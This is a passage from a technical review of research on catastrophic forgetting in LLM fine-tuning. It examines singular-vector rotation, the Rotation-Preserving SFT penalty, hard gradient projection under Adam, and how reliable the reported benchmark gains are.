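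### Why small updates mostly move the vectors

A short calculation shows that almost any small update to a large matrix rotates its singular vectors while leaving its singular values stable. Jin and colleagues, who don't include this calculation in either of their papers, treat the pattern as a finding about fine-tuning.

When a small update E is added to an n × n matrix W = UΣVᵀ, each singular value σᵢ changes, to a first approximation, by uᵢᵀEvᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of M = UᵀEV. The off-diagonal entries of M rotate the singular vectors. Because U and V preserve lengths, M and E have the same sum of squared entries.

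If the update is random and favours no direction, every entry of M has the same squared size on average. In an n × n matrix, n of the n² entries are on the diagonal, so changes to the singular values account for n/n² = 1/n of the update's squared size. For a matrix 4,096 wide, that is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. The remaining 99.98% turns the singular vectors. The share is also 1/4,096 for Llama's key matrix, which has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns.

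Random noise, harmless training and harmful training could therefore all leave the singular values almost unchanged. The diagonal entries of M are as likely to be negative as positive, which matches Jin and colleagues' finding that changes in the singular values look like noise around zero. This pattern can arise even if neither SFT nor RL tends to favour rotation.

For a random update, the change in singular values accounts for only 1/64 of the distance between the early and late matrices, because distance is the square root of squared size. Restoring the old values therefore moves the late matrix by only that much, while restoring the old vectors moves it nearly all the way back. Restoring the vectors may have the larger effect only because it changes the matrix more.

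Some real updates put a far larger share of their change into the singular values than a random update would. Si and colleagues found that the largest singular values grew consistently when Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on commonsense questions. A restoration experiment on such a model would be more informative, because a hybrid of the old vectors and new singular values would keep a substantial part of the change. Researchers could test whether fine-tuning favours rotation by comparing the share of the squared update that goes into the singular values with 1/n. Jin and colleagues don't make that comparison in either of their papers.

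### What the partial restorations add

The stage-by-stage results are more useful because a partial restoration leaves much of the weight change in place. In Llama, restoring the top 768 vectors improved OOD accuracy, while ID accuracy fell markedly only when the top 2,560 were restored. If this pattern holds up, the harmful part of the update is concentrated in the leading directions, and a model could regain OOD accuracy without losing most of what it learned. This does not follow from the full hybrid being nearly identical to the early matrix, and it is the best support from the restoration experiments for protecting the leading directions during training.

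The evidence for a precise location is weak, however. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points on 234 hands, and the papers compare many ranks and layers, so some apparent peaks will be due to chance. The stages are also cumulative. The "last 1,024" vectors in Llama's result were restored only after the other 3,072, and might have a different effect if restored alone.

Restoring the old singular vectors at only some ranks can also damage a matrix. In the earlier near-tie example, the entries 5.01 and 5.00 become 5.00 and 5.01. A hybrid with the old first vector and the new second vector uses the same direction twice and leaves out the other, so its entries are 10.01 and 0, although neither original matrix has an entry above 5.01. The same can happen in the hybrids of Jin and colleagues when the cut falls between two nearly equal singular values, which could explain some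 of the ups and downs between ranks.

Restoring whole layers avoids that problem, since each restored layer is close to its early version. The results suggest that Llama's OOD loss depends more on the outer layers and its new skill more on the middle ones. But copying those layers directly from the early checkpoint should give almost the same result without an SVD, so the layer results help locate the forgetting but do not show that rotation caused it.

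### Controls that would isolate rotation

The limitations section of the later paper acknowledges that the restorations "do not constitute a complete causal theory" and that changes in the model's internal representations, the reward design and how the model samples answers may also contribute.

A better test would undo equally large parts of the update in different directions. Restoring the top 768 of 4,096 singular directions on both the input and output sides would undo about 34% of a random update, measured by squared size, provided the cut falls at a wide gap between singular values. A control would undo the part of the update that involves 768 random directions on each side, scaled to the same size. If restoring the top directions recovered more OOD accuracy than several random choices did, with no greater loss of ID accuracy, the advantage would be hard to attribute to the amount of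 weight change undone. If the random choices did as well, it would make little difference which directions a method protected.

That control would test whether the leading directions are special, but not whether turning them does more harm than changing their singular values. To test that, researchers could make two separate edits of equal size to the early checkpoint, one that turns the leading vectors and keeps the singular values, and one that changes the singular values and keeps the vectors. They would then compare how much each edit lowers OOD accuracy. Jin and colleagues report neither experiment.

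## Why dominant directions might matter, and what each constraint holds fixed

The partial restorations in Llama suggest that changes to the leading singular directions cause most of the harm, but they don't explain why those directions would matter more than others. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes an explanation based on the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a low point. The assumptions behind this argument hold only partly, and the penalty based on it leaves the dominant subspace free to rotate, despite the method's name.

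### Curvature and forgetting

Write all the weights of a model as one long vector w, and the change that fine-tuning makes as Δ. For a small change, the loss on any task is approximately

l(w + Δ) ≈ l(w) + g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient (the slope of the loss in each direction) and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature).

The model still has a lot to learn on the fine-tuning task, so the slope of the loss is steep and a step downhill lowers it through the first-order term, which accounts for the learning. On abilities the model already has, earlier training may have brought the loss close to a minimum, where the slope is nearly zero and only the second-order term is left. No direction curves downwards at a minimum, so any movement raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, and in this picture the second-order term accounts for the forgetting.

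How much the loss rises depends on the direction of the step. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the steep direction and by 0.005 in the flat one. Fine-tuning could avoid most of the forgetting by not moving the weights in the steep directions, as long as changes in the flat ones are enough to learn the new task.

The OOD loss probably doesn't start near a minimum, at least for Llama, since ordinary SFT on mathematics raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GPQA score from 27.6 to 32.7. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* acknowledges this. The paper multiplies the OOD gradient by the weight change in each layer and concludes that, to first order, Llama's updates mostly helped OOD performance, while the signal for the two Qwen models was weaker and changed sign between layers. The sign convention is unclear, because the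 main text treats Llama's "mostly positive" alignment as beneficial, but the appendix defines the measure so that negative values mean a falling loss. Where fine-tuning updates do reduce the OOD loss, constraining the weights can block useful learning as well as forgetting.

### Fisher information as a stand-in for curvature

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store. Researchers often use Fisher information instead, because it requires only first derivatives. The Fisher matrix is the average of ∇log π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ over prompts x and answers y that the model generates. A direction has high Fisher information if a small step along it changes the model's answer probabilities a lot. When those probabilities match the data, the Fisher matrix equals the expected Hessian of the SFT loss.

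In practice, people usually compute the gradients on reference answers instead of the model's own, which gives the "empirical Fisher". This can be a bad estimate of the loss's curvature when the model's predictions are poor. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the first a probability p, with log-odds z. The curvature of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), but the squared gradient is (1 − p)² when the first answer is correct and p² when the second is.

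Now suppose the first answer is correct 90% of the time. If the model has learned this, p is 0.9 and the average squared gradient is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the curvature. If the model has learned the reverse, p is 0.1 and the average squared gradient is 0.73, while the curvature is still 0.09. The empirical Fisher is then about eight times too large. The empirical Fisher is therefore most reliable for abilities the model has mastered.

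Elastic weight consolidation (2017) uses Fisher information directly. It adds (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² to the training loss, where θᵢ is a weight, θ₀,ᵢ is its pretrained value and Fᵢ is its estimated Fisher information. Estimating Fᵢ takes extra computation and data that exercise the abilities worth keeping. RPSFT replaces the estimate with the SVD of the pretrained weights, which needs no data and takes about three minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

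### How much of the sensitivity lies in the leading directions

The leading singular directions of a weight matrix are not necessarily those along which the loss is steepest. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. In the singular basis, the entry linking input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ is (uᵢ·δ)(vⱼ·x), which does not contain the singular values. It is large when x has a large component along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to the output along uᵢ. Some overlap between leading and steep directions is still plausible, because pretraining builds the matrix from many updates of this form, and directions with frequent large gradients may end up with large singular values.

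*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* checks for this overlap with a gradient-energy measurement. For each sampled example t, it takes the gradient matrix Gₜ and computes

Σₜ‖UᵣᵀGₜVᵣ‖² / Σₜ‖Gₜ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and Uᵣ and Vᵣ hold the top r output and input directions. The result is the share of the total squared gradient that lies between the leading directions. In the query matrix of the first attention layer, a block with about 5% of the coordinates holds about 20% of this energy, in one Llama and two Qwen models.

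A gradient with no preferred direction would put 5% of its energy in that block, so the leading directions are about four times as sensitive as expected by chance. But the other 80% of the energy lies outside the block, so if the measurement is a fair guide to curvature, most of the sensitivity is in coordinates that RPSFT does not protect. The measurement also covers only one matrix per model, while RPSFT applies the same protected rank throughout the network.

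That rank, 768, covers a larger share of a square matrix in narrower models. It covers 3.5% of the coordinates in Llama, which is 4,096 wide, 4.6% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which is 3,584 wide, and 14% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, which is 2,048 wide.

The paper recommends choosing the rank for a new model by computing gradients on a small batch of OOD data and taking the smallest block that holds about 20% of the energy. This weakens one of the method's advantages, that training itself needs no extra data. A developer who does not know which abilities are at risk has no such batch.

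### The four blocks of an update

As in the previous section, M = UᵀΔWV is the weight change ΔW written in the singular basis of the original matrix. Splitting M after row k and column k gives four blocks, with A and B on top and C and D below. Each block maps one group of input directions to one group of output directions.

| Block | Input directions | Output directions | Share of coordinates (4,096 wide, k = 768) |
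|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top k | Top k | 3.5% |
| B | Rest | Top k | 15.2% |
| C | Top k | Rest | 15.2% |
| D | Rest | Rest | 66.0% |

The protection methods differ in which of these blocks they restrain. In the formulas below, G is the gradient, W₀ is the pretrained matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty strength.

| Method | What it does | Blocks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided hard projection | Replaces G with (I − UₖUₖᵀ)G(I − VₖVₖᵀ) | Removes A, B and C |
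| One-sided hard projection | Replaces G with (I − UₖUₖᵀ)G | Removes A and B |
| RPSFT | Adds λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖² to the loss | Penalises A |
| L2 anchor | Adds λ‖W − W₀‖² to the loss | Penalises A, B, C and D |

Jin and colleagues use the two-sided projection, which blocks change in about a third of the coordinates. RPSFT rests on the same hypothesis, but it only discourages change, and it does so in about a tenth as many coordinates.

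An exact two-sided projection keeps the top k singular values and vectors fixed unless a singular value from block D grows larger than one of the protected ones. The angles Jin and colleagues measured after protected training only partly fit this. The leading input directions turned by 0.0 degrees up to rank 256 and by 0.7 degrees at rank 384, but by 11.8 degrees at rank 512, compared with 13.9 degrees without protection.

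If the method had protected 512 or more directions perfectly, the angle at rank 512 would also have been zero. Either it protected fewer directions, or training changed some of the protected ones. Rounding could cause such changes, particularly if the singular values on either side of the cut are almost equal. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam could also cause them, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately and can turn a projected gradient into an update with components in A, B and C.

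A soft penalty allows some movement. At any stationary point of training, the size of block A is at most the size of the task gradient divided by 2λ, so a stronger penalty keeps the block closer to its starting value. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* also models training as a continuous flow down the gradient, in which any drift in block A decays exponentially at rate 2λ.

The paper's training settings do not fit this second result. Its Llama run used a peak learning rate of one millionth and, judging by the dataset size and reported throughput, took about 31,000 steps. With λ = 1, plain gradient descent would shrink a deviation by at most about 6% over that many steps. The penalty had a much larger effect in practice, since a version covering every singular direction kept Llama's mathematics scores close to their starting values. An adaptive optimiser would explain the difference,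 because it can turn a small but steady gradient into full-size steps. In that case, however, the exponential formula no longer describes the training.

The paper also treats the full-rank version as identical to an L2 anchor, which is correct only for square matrices. Llama's feed-forward up-projection has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, so its compact SVD has 4,096 output directions. A penalty on those directions covers 29% of the matrix's coordinates and leaves the rest unconstrained. The paper's proof extends the basis to all 14,336 outputs, but its sample code uses the compact version. Running this code at full rank as a baseline therefore constrains the weights less than a true L2 anchor would.

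### Tilting the subspace and mixing within it

"Rotation" can mean that the whole dominant subspace tilts towards directions outside it, or that the singular vectors turn among themselves within a fixed subspace. Principal angles between the old and new top-k subspaces measure only the tilt. The sine of the largest angle equals the size of the new top-k vectors' component orthogonal to the old top-k subspace, as *An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) sets out.

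For a small update, output direction uᵢ inside the top k turns towards uⱼ outside it by about

(σᵢMⱼᵢ + σⱼMᵢⱼ) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²) radians.

The entry Mⱼᵢ belongs to block C and Mᵢⱼ to block B. Since σᵢ is larger than σⱼ, block C tilts the output directions more than block B does. For input directions the two entries swap places, so block B has the larger effect. A theorem in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) gives a strict upper bound with the same structure, in which A and D matter only because they can change the gap between the singular values.

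To first order, only B and C tilt the dominant subspace, and RPSFT penalises neither. The diagonal entries of block A change the leading singular values, and its off-diagonal entries mix the leading singular vectors with one another.

Suppose RPSFT protects the top direction (k = 1) of the matrix diag(10, 1), which has 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If training changes both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.5, the top vector turns by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.5 / (10 − 1), so θ is 3.2 degrees. The top-left entry is still 10, so the RPSFT penalty is zero.

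If the matrix is instead diag(10, 9, 1) and the top two directions are protected (k = 2), the same change of 0.5 between the first and second directions gives tan 2θ = 1. Each of the two vectors turns by 22.5 degrees, because 10 and 9 are close together. They turn within the plane they already span, so the protected subspace does not move, but RPSFT still penalises the change in full.

| Change | Turn of the top vector | Tilt of the protected subspace | RPSFT penalty | L2 penalty |
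|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 1), k = 1, off-diagonal entries of 0.5 | 3.2° | 3.2° | 0 | 0.5λ |
| diag(10, 9, 1), k = 2, entries of 0.5 between the first two directions | 22.5° | 0° | 0.5λ | 0.5λ |
| diag(10, 1), k = 1, top entry raised to 11 | 0° | 0° | λ | λ |

The two-sided projection would block all three changes. Wedin's theorem does not separate them cleanly, because its bound includes block A along with B and C. In the second example, the true tilt is zero, but the version of the bound in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) allows a tilt of up to about 5.4 degrees.

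The rotated and stretched 2 × 2 matrices from the introduction to the SVD also show that RPSFT, when it protects a single direction, hardly penalizes rotating that direction but fully penalizes stretching it. With k = 1 and λ = 1, the penalty on the rotated matrix is 0.16, although the squared size of the change is 10. The penalty on the stretched matrix is 1, which equals the squared size of its change.

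At the default rank, block A has 589,824 coordinates, and only 768 of them are stretches. Nearly all the others mix leading vectors with one another, so the penalty mainly prevents this mixing. Experiments with RPSFT test the effect of preserving how the matrix acts among its leading directions. They do not directly test whether keeping the dominant subspace in place improves OOD robustness.

### Why RPSFT still measures less rotation

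*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that its method reduces the rotation of the dominant subspaces in all three models, which seems to contradict this analysis. The rank used to measure the angles probably explains part of the discrepancy. The paper compares at most the top 512 output directions, while the penalty protects the top 768. RPSFT therefore penalises a tilt of the top 512 towards directions 513 to 768, because that change falls inside block A.

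For example, if the top two directions of the matrix diag(10, 9, 1) are protected, turning the first towards the second counts as rotation when measured at rank 1 but not at rank 2. RPSFT would reduce the angle at rank 1 without holding the protected plane in place.

In a square Llama matrix, directions 513 to 768 make up only 7% of the output directions outside the top 512. But their singular values are the closest to those of the top 512, so an update of a given size rotates the top-512 subspace towards them more easily than towards the others. Suppressing these rotations could lower the average angle considerably.

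The penalty might also make the whole update smaller. Changing block A changes the inputs to later layers and therefore the gradients for every other block, so the weights may move less in B and C too. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure the tilt at exactly rank 768, where mixing inside the protected block does not affect the result, and report the total distance the weights moved. If RPSFT showed less tilt at that rank than ordinary SFT for the same total movement, it would be protecting the subspace through an effect that the first-order analysis does not capture.

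### When a direction is worth protecting

Protecting dominant directions can limit learning, because the new task may need to change them. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* analyzes this trade-off separately for each coordinate of the update. For a movement of size δ along one coordinate, the paper approximates the change in ID loss as −gδ + ½hδ², where g is the strength of the new task's gradient along that coordinate and h is the ID curvature. It approximates the change in OOD loss as ½cδ², where c is the OOD curvature.

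Without protection, the best step for the new task is g/h. The penalty λδ² shortens it to g/(h + 2λ). If β is the weight that a developer puts on OOD loss relative to ID loss, protecting the coordinate is worthwhile when

c > λh / (β(h + λ)).

For example, if g, h, λ and β are all 1 and c is 2, the threshold is 0.5, so the rule favours protection.

| | Step δ | Change in ID loss | Change in OOD loss |
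|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1 | −0.500 | +1.000 |
| Protected | 0.333 | −0.278 | +0.111 |

Protecting the coordinate raises the loss on the new task by 0.222 but avoids an increase of 0.889 on the old ones. If c were 0.25, protection would still raise the new-task loss by 0.222 but would avoid an increase of only 0.111 on the old tasks, so it would be better to leave the coordinate free.

The new task's push g cancels out of the rule, so a large g is not in itself a reason to protect a direction or to leave it free. As λ grows, the penalty approaches a hard constraint and the threshold rises towards h/β. With equal weights on old and new tasks, freezing a coordinate therefore helps only if the old tasks are more sensitive to it than the new task is.

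The rule does not include singular values either, so it leads to protecting a top-k block only if OOD sensitivity is concentrated there. The paper's proof that protecting too many directions must hurt assumes the extreme case, in which coordinates outside some leading block have no OOD sensitivity. The gradient-energy measurement suggests otherwise, since 80% of the energy lies outside the 5% block. The proof therefore does not establish a limit on the useful rank for real models, though one may exist.

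Under the same model, a better penalty than RPSFT's would weight each coordinate in proportion to its own OOD curvature. The combined objective is gδ − ½hδ² − ½βcδ², and a penalty λδ² reproduces it exactly when λ = βc/2. In the numerical case, λ = 1 happens to be this ideal value. Elastic weight consolidation is meant to provide this kind of weighting. RPSFT uses one value of λ inside block A and zero everywhere else, which takes less computation, but its results depend on how closely that pattern matches the true sensitivities.

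All of this assumes that coordinates do not interact and that the OOD slope is zero. The formula overstates the benefit of protection in Llama, where the slope appears to favour some OOD tasks.

### Forgetting through the style of the answers

The curvature argument does not explain why the update has the direction it does. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* offers a reason why SFT pushes the weights in a harmful direction. In the paper's classifier model, forgetting results from the style of correct answers.

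In its model, each possible output has a meaning and a phrasing. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" mean the same thing. An output's score is the sum of a semantic part, which all phrasings of an answer share, and a style part, which averages to zero across those phrasings. The model picks the single output with the highest total score.

A style preference can therefore change the meaning of the answer. Suppose that, for some prompt, the correct answer has a semantic score of 1.0 and the wrong answer has 0.6. If the favoured phrasing of the correct answer gets a style bonus of 0.1 and the favoured phrasing of the wrong answer gets 0.7, the totals are 1.1 and 1.3, and the model answers wrongly. The model could have learned the larger bonus from training examples in which that phrasing was correct.

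For the same model and prompt, SFT and RL change the semantic part in the same direction, with the RL step scaled by the probability the model gives to the correct meaning. In the style part, if the model starts with no preference among phrasings, RL with exact gradients never creates one. SFT does create a preference, and the average input of the new task partly determines the direction of that change, so the preference can spread to old prompts that resemble the new ones.

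The paper proves that SFT causes errors on a task the model had mastered if the new task's average input is not zero and the training answers favour one phrasing more strongly in one class than in the other. This result covers only a limited stretch of training, and with a small enough step size, the errors on both tasks eventually fall to zero because both tasks follow the same underlying rule.

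Simulations of training on eight tasks in a row agree with the theory. When each step averaged over 10,000 prompts, RL forgot nothing and SFT forgot something at every learning rate. The difference disappeared when the training answers used all phrasings equally, or when the average input was zero. With only 25 prompts per task, RL also forgot, but less than SFT. The classifier produces a single token from fixed representations of the prompt, so the size of the effect in real fine-tuning is unknown.

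This account is compatible with the curvature argument, although it does not involve singular vectors. Style could determine which directions the update changes, while curvature determines how much harm those changes could do. If the average input of the new task happened to lie along the leading input directions, restraining changes to those directions would also limit the damage from style.

If style is the main cause of the forgetting, training on several correct phrasings of each answer should prevent most of it without constraining the weights. If sensitive directions are the main cause, protecting the leading ones should help even when the phrasings vary. Researchers could test both explanations by fine-tuning a model on the same problems with one phrasing or several, each with and without protecting those directions.

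## Training runs that protect the dominant directions

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to train a model twice on the same data, with and without protection of its dominant directions, and compare the OOD scores. The idea of protecting these directions predates the research on rotation. In 2024, Franke, Hefenbrock and Hutter proposed using the SVD of a model's weight matrices to limit forgetting, in *Preserving Principal Subspaces to Reduce Catastrophic Forgetting in Fine-tuning*. Most earlier remedies mixed old training data into the new, which is impossible when developers no longer have the old data. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* classes the 2024 method as a hard projection, the same type of method that Jin and colleagues later tried on the card game.

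### Hard projection on the card game

Jin and colleagues ran SFT with and without the two-sided projection, which removes everything in each gradient that involves the top k singular directions. They updated all the model's weights but applied the projection only to selected attention and feed-forward matrices. The table gives accuracy in percent at 12 checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | OOD, plain SFT | OOD, protected | ID, plain SFT | ID, protected |
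|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| 200 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 31.6 | 26.1 |
| 300 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 37.2 | 34.2 |
| 400 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| 500 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 45.7 | 44.9 |
| 600 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 50.0 | 47.9 |
| 700 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| 800 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 900 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 66.7 | 70.4 |
| 1,100 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 68.4 | 72.7 |
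| 1,200 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 |

Protection raised OOD accuracy at nine of the 12 checkpoints, lowered it at two and made no difference at one. The average gain was 1.6 points, or about four of the 234 hands. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the individual gains could be chance. The gain at checkpoint 800 is about two standard errors, but because it is the largest of 12, it could also be chance. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they all come from one pair of training runs.

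Both models averaged about 16% OOD accuracy over the first three checkpoints. Over the last five, the unprotected model averaged 5.7% and the protected one 8.5%. Protection therefore prevented about a quarter of the decline, but the protected model still lost about half its accuracy.

The protected model also learned the game more slowly at first. Its ID accuracy averaged 2.7 points lower over the first six checkpoints, but 2.1 points higher over the last six. A model that has learned less may also have forgotten less, so it is fairer to compare the two at similar ID accuracy. When ID accuracy was between 36% and 38%, protection had no clear advantage on OOD hands: the unprotected model scored 16.2% and 11.5% at two checkpoints, and the protected one scored 13.7%. When ID accuracy was between 66% and 71%, the unprotected model averaged 6.0% on OOD hands and the protected one averaged 9.5%,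 so any benefit seems to come late in training.

The experiment also provides some evidence against rotation as the main cause of forgetting. In the protected model, the leading 256 input directions did not measurably turn, but OOD accuracy halved, so most of the loss must have come from something other than their rotation. Rotation elsewhere could still be the cause, since Jin and colleagues published no angles for the output directions and left some matrices unprotected. Even without protection, the same 256 directions turned by less than one degree, so the method had little rotation to prevent.

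Jin and colleagues report no repeat of either run and do not name the model. It may be Llama, because ID accuracy rises much as it did in Llama's main SFT run. That run ended at checkpoint 1,100 with an OOD accuracy of 9.0%, while the unprotected model here scored 6.9% at the same checkpoint. If both are Llama, this 2.1-point difference between two ordinary runs is larger than the average gain from protection. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary and present it as a check on their analysis, not a finished algorithm.

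### What Adam does to a projected gradient

The projection may also have protected less than its formula suggests, because optimisers such as Adam can turn part of a projected gradient back towards the protected directions. To measure how much this matters, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 60 Adam steps on eight examples, with 99% of the singular directions protected. Every version learned the examples almost perfectly, so they differed in their side effects.

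| What they projected | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and Adam's final update | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's final update only | 0% | 0.13 |

Even when the gradient was projected, most of the change returned to the protected directions. If Jin and colleagues used Adam with a projected gradient, their test understates the effect a strict projection could have.

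The table also shows that leakage does not predict the damage. The version that projected both the gradient and the update kept the protected directions exactly fixed but raised the loss more than four times as much as the version with 69% leakage. Step size may explain this. Adam adjusts for the size of the gradient, so a gradient that projection has made tiny still produces a full-size step. If the projection comes after Adam instead, it shrinks the step itself. The most successful version may therefore have done well partly because it moved the weights least, the same confound that weakens the restoration experiments.

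### RPSFT against plain SFT

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (RPSFT) ran tests closer to ordinary practice, training three instruction-tuned models on about 25,000 worked solutions from OpenR1-Math, a public mathematics collection. The two Qwen2.5 models went through the data 12 times. Llama-3.1-8B went through it 20 times because its untuned version was weaker at mathematics. All runs updated every weight, and RPSFT used its default protected rank of 768 and penalty strength of 1.

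The model gave between 4 and 16 answers to each question on the six ID benchmarks, which range from school competitions to university problems, and 4 answers to each question on the six OOD benchmarks. The paper reports Avg@k, the mean accuracy over the k answers, and Pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the k answers was correct.

| Model | Average | Before training | Plain SFT | RPSFT | RPSFT minus SFT |
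|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ID Avg@k | 17.64 | 25.70 | 26.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OOD Avg@4 | 41.57 | 43.31 | 43.40 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ID Avg@k | 36.53 | 37.81 | 39.20 | +1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OOD Avg@4 | 54.08 | 52.66 | 53.41 | +0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ID Avg@k | 26.65 | 25.65 | 26.86 | +1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | OOD Avg@4 | 47.32 | 41.12 | 42.76 | +1.64 |

RPSFT scored higher than plain SFT on every average in the table, so the penalty improved OOD performance without lowering mathematics scores. Its Pass@k scores were also higher, by 2.9, 0.3 and 0.2 points on the ID benchmarks and by 2.1, 0.5 and 0.8 points on the OOD benchmarks, with the models in the same order.

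RPSFT's gains are small compared with the forgetting. Plain SFT lowered the smaller Qwen model's OOD average by 6.2 points, and RPSFT prevented about a quarter of that loss. It prevented about half of the larger Qwen model's loss, which was only 1.4 points. Llama's OOD average rose during plain SFT, so there was no average loss to prevent. RPSFT's average for Llama was 0.09 points higher than plain SFT's, but only because of the safety benchmark. On the other five benchmarks, RPSFT averaged 0.4 points lower.

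Instruction following was one of the abilities that SFT damaged most in the Qwen models, and the penalty prevented part of the loss. The larger model's IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.5 with plain SFT and to 58.3 with RPSFT. The smaller model's score fell from 58.1 to 48.0 with plain SFT and to 49.7 with RPSFT.

An earlier evaluation in the same paper, with one answer per question, makes the method look considerably better.

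| Model | OOD gain over SFT, one answer | OOD gain over SFT, four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.64 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.04 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.91 | 1.64 |

The average gain over the three models fell from 2.5 points with one answer to 0.8 with four. Averaging four answers reduces the effect of luck, so the four-answer figures are the better estimates. Llama's gain fell on every benchmark, most of all on MMLU-Pro, where RPSFT led plain SFT by 5.7 points with one answer but trailed it by 3.2 points with four.

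### How reliable the scores are

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* doesn't give its test-set sizes, but readers can infer them from the scores, because accuracy on n questions must be a multiple of 1/n. All the one-answer MMLU-Pro scores are multiples of 1/70. For example, 52.86% is 37 out of 70. The full benchmark has more than 12,000 questions, so the paper almost certainly used a subset of 70. The other OOD scores fit 405 questions for SuperGPQA (a broader set of graduate-level questions), 448 for GPQA, 541 for IFEval, 684 for TruthfulQA and 1,000 for the safety benchmark.

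The OOD average gives each benchmark equal weight, so one MMLU-Pro question counts as much as 14 safety questions. When the model answers each question once, one more correct answer on MMLU-Pro raises the average by 0.24 points, more than twice Llama's gain in the four-answer evaluation.

At these sizes, the OOD average has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points with one answer per question, and MMLU-Pro accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. With four answers per question, random sampling of answers alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of up to about 0.9 points. The gains for Llama and the larger Qwen model are therefore within one standard error of zero, and the smaller Qwen model's gain is nearly two standard errors above zero. The three gains average 0.8 points, with a standard error of up to 0.5. This suggests a small benefit on these questions, but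 a different set of questions could change the result.

The paper reports neither error bars nor the number of random seeds it used, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Two runs with the same settings can score differently because they see the data in a different order, so readers cannot tell whether a second RPSFT run would beat a second SFT run.

Average pass@k on the mathematics benchmarks is also fragile because a few questions can shift it noticeably. Each AIME benchmark has 30 questions and AMC23 has 40, yet each counts for a sixth of the average. RPSFT's 2.9-point lead over SFT on Llama comes mostly from solving two more AIME25 questions and three more AMC23 questions.

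Some of the printed scores may be copying errors. After plain SFT, the larger Qwen model has exactly the same scores as the untouched model on MATH-500 (72.85) and OlympiadBench (37.41 for mean accuracy and 54.96 for Pass@4). Three exact matches are unlikely after 12 passes over the training data. Without these two benchmarks, RPSFT's lead in mean ID accuracy is still about 1.4 points.

The SFT baselines for the Qwen models also appear to be the runs that Jin and colleagues used to show forgetting on public benchmarks. The one-answer scores in the two papers are the same on all six OOD benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are not independent evidence that SFT causes forgetting. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* is listed at ICML 2026 with six authors, four of whom also wrote the earlier paper.

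The smaller Qwen model's SFT scores match those at checkpoint 600 of the series that Jin and colleagues followed to checkpoint 2,400, which places the comparison at that point in training. The model's instruction following kept getting worse afterward. The paper compares all methods at the same checkpoints, which is fair, but RPSFT's advantage could be larger or smaller after more training. A plot of ID and OOD scores across the whole run would show how the advantage changes, as the card-game table does for hard projection.

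### Reinforcement learning after RPSFT

Running RL after SFT could erase the benefit of protection by recovering the abilities that unprotected SFT loses. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested this with 100 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on mathematics problems. The RL stage had no penalty. The table gives the final scores.

| Model | ID Avg@k, SFT then RL | ID Avg@k, RPSFT then RL | OOD Avg@4, SFT then RL | OOD Avg@4, RPSFT then RL |
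|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.99 | 27.36 | 43.89 | 45.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.24 | 45.56 | 55.15 | 56.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.73 | 28.96 | 44.04 | 45.46 |

The advantage remained after RL, with OOD gains of 1.3, 1.1 and 1.4 points, which are more consistent across models than the gains before RL. Their average of 1.3 points is at least two and a half times the standard error from answer sampling, which makes this the best evidence for RPSFT in the paper. But the paper reports only one final score for each combination of model and method, so a lucky SFT run would raise the scores both before and after RL. Also, more than half of Llama's gain comes from the 70 MMLU-Pro questions.

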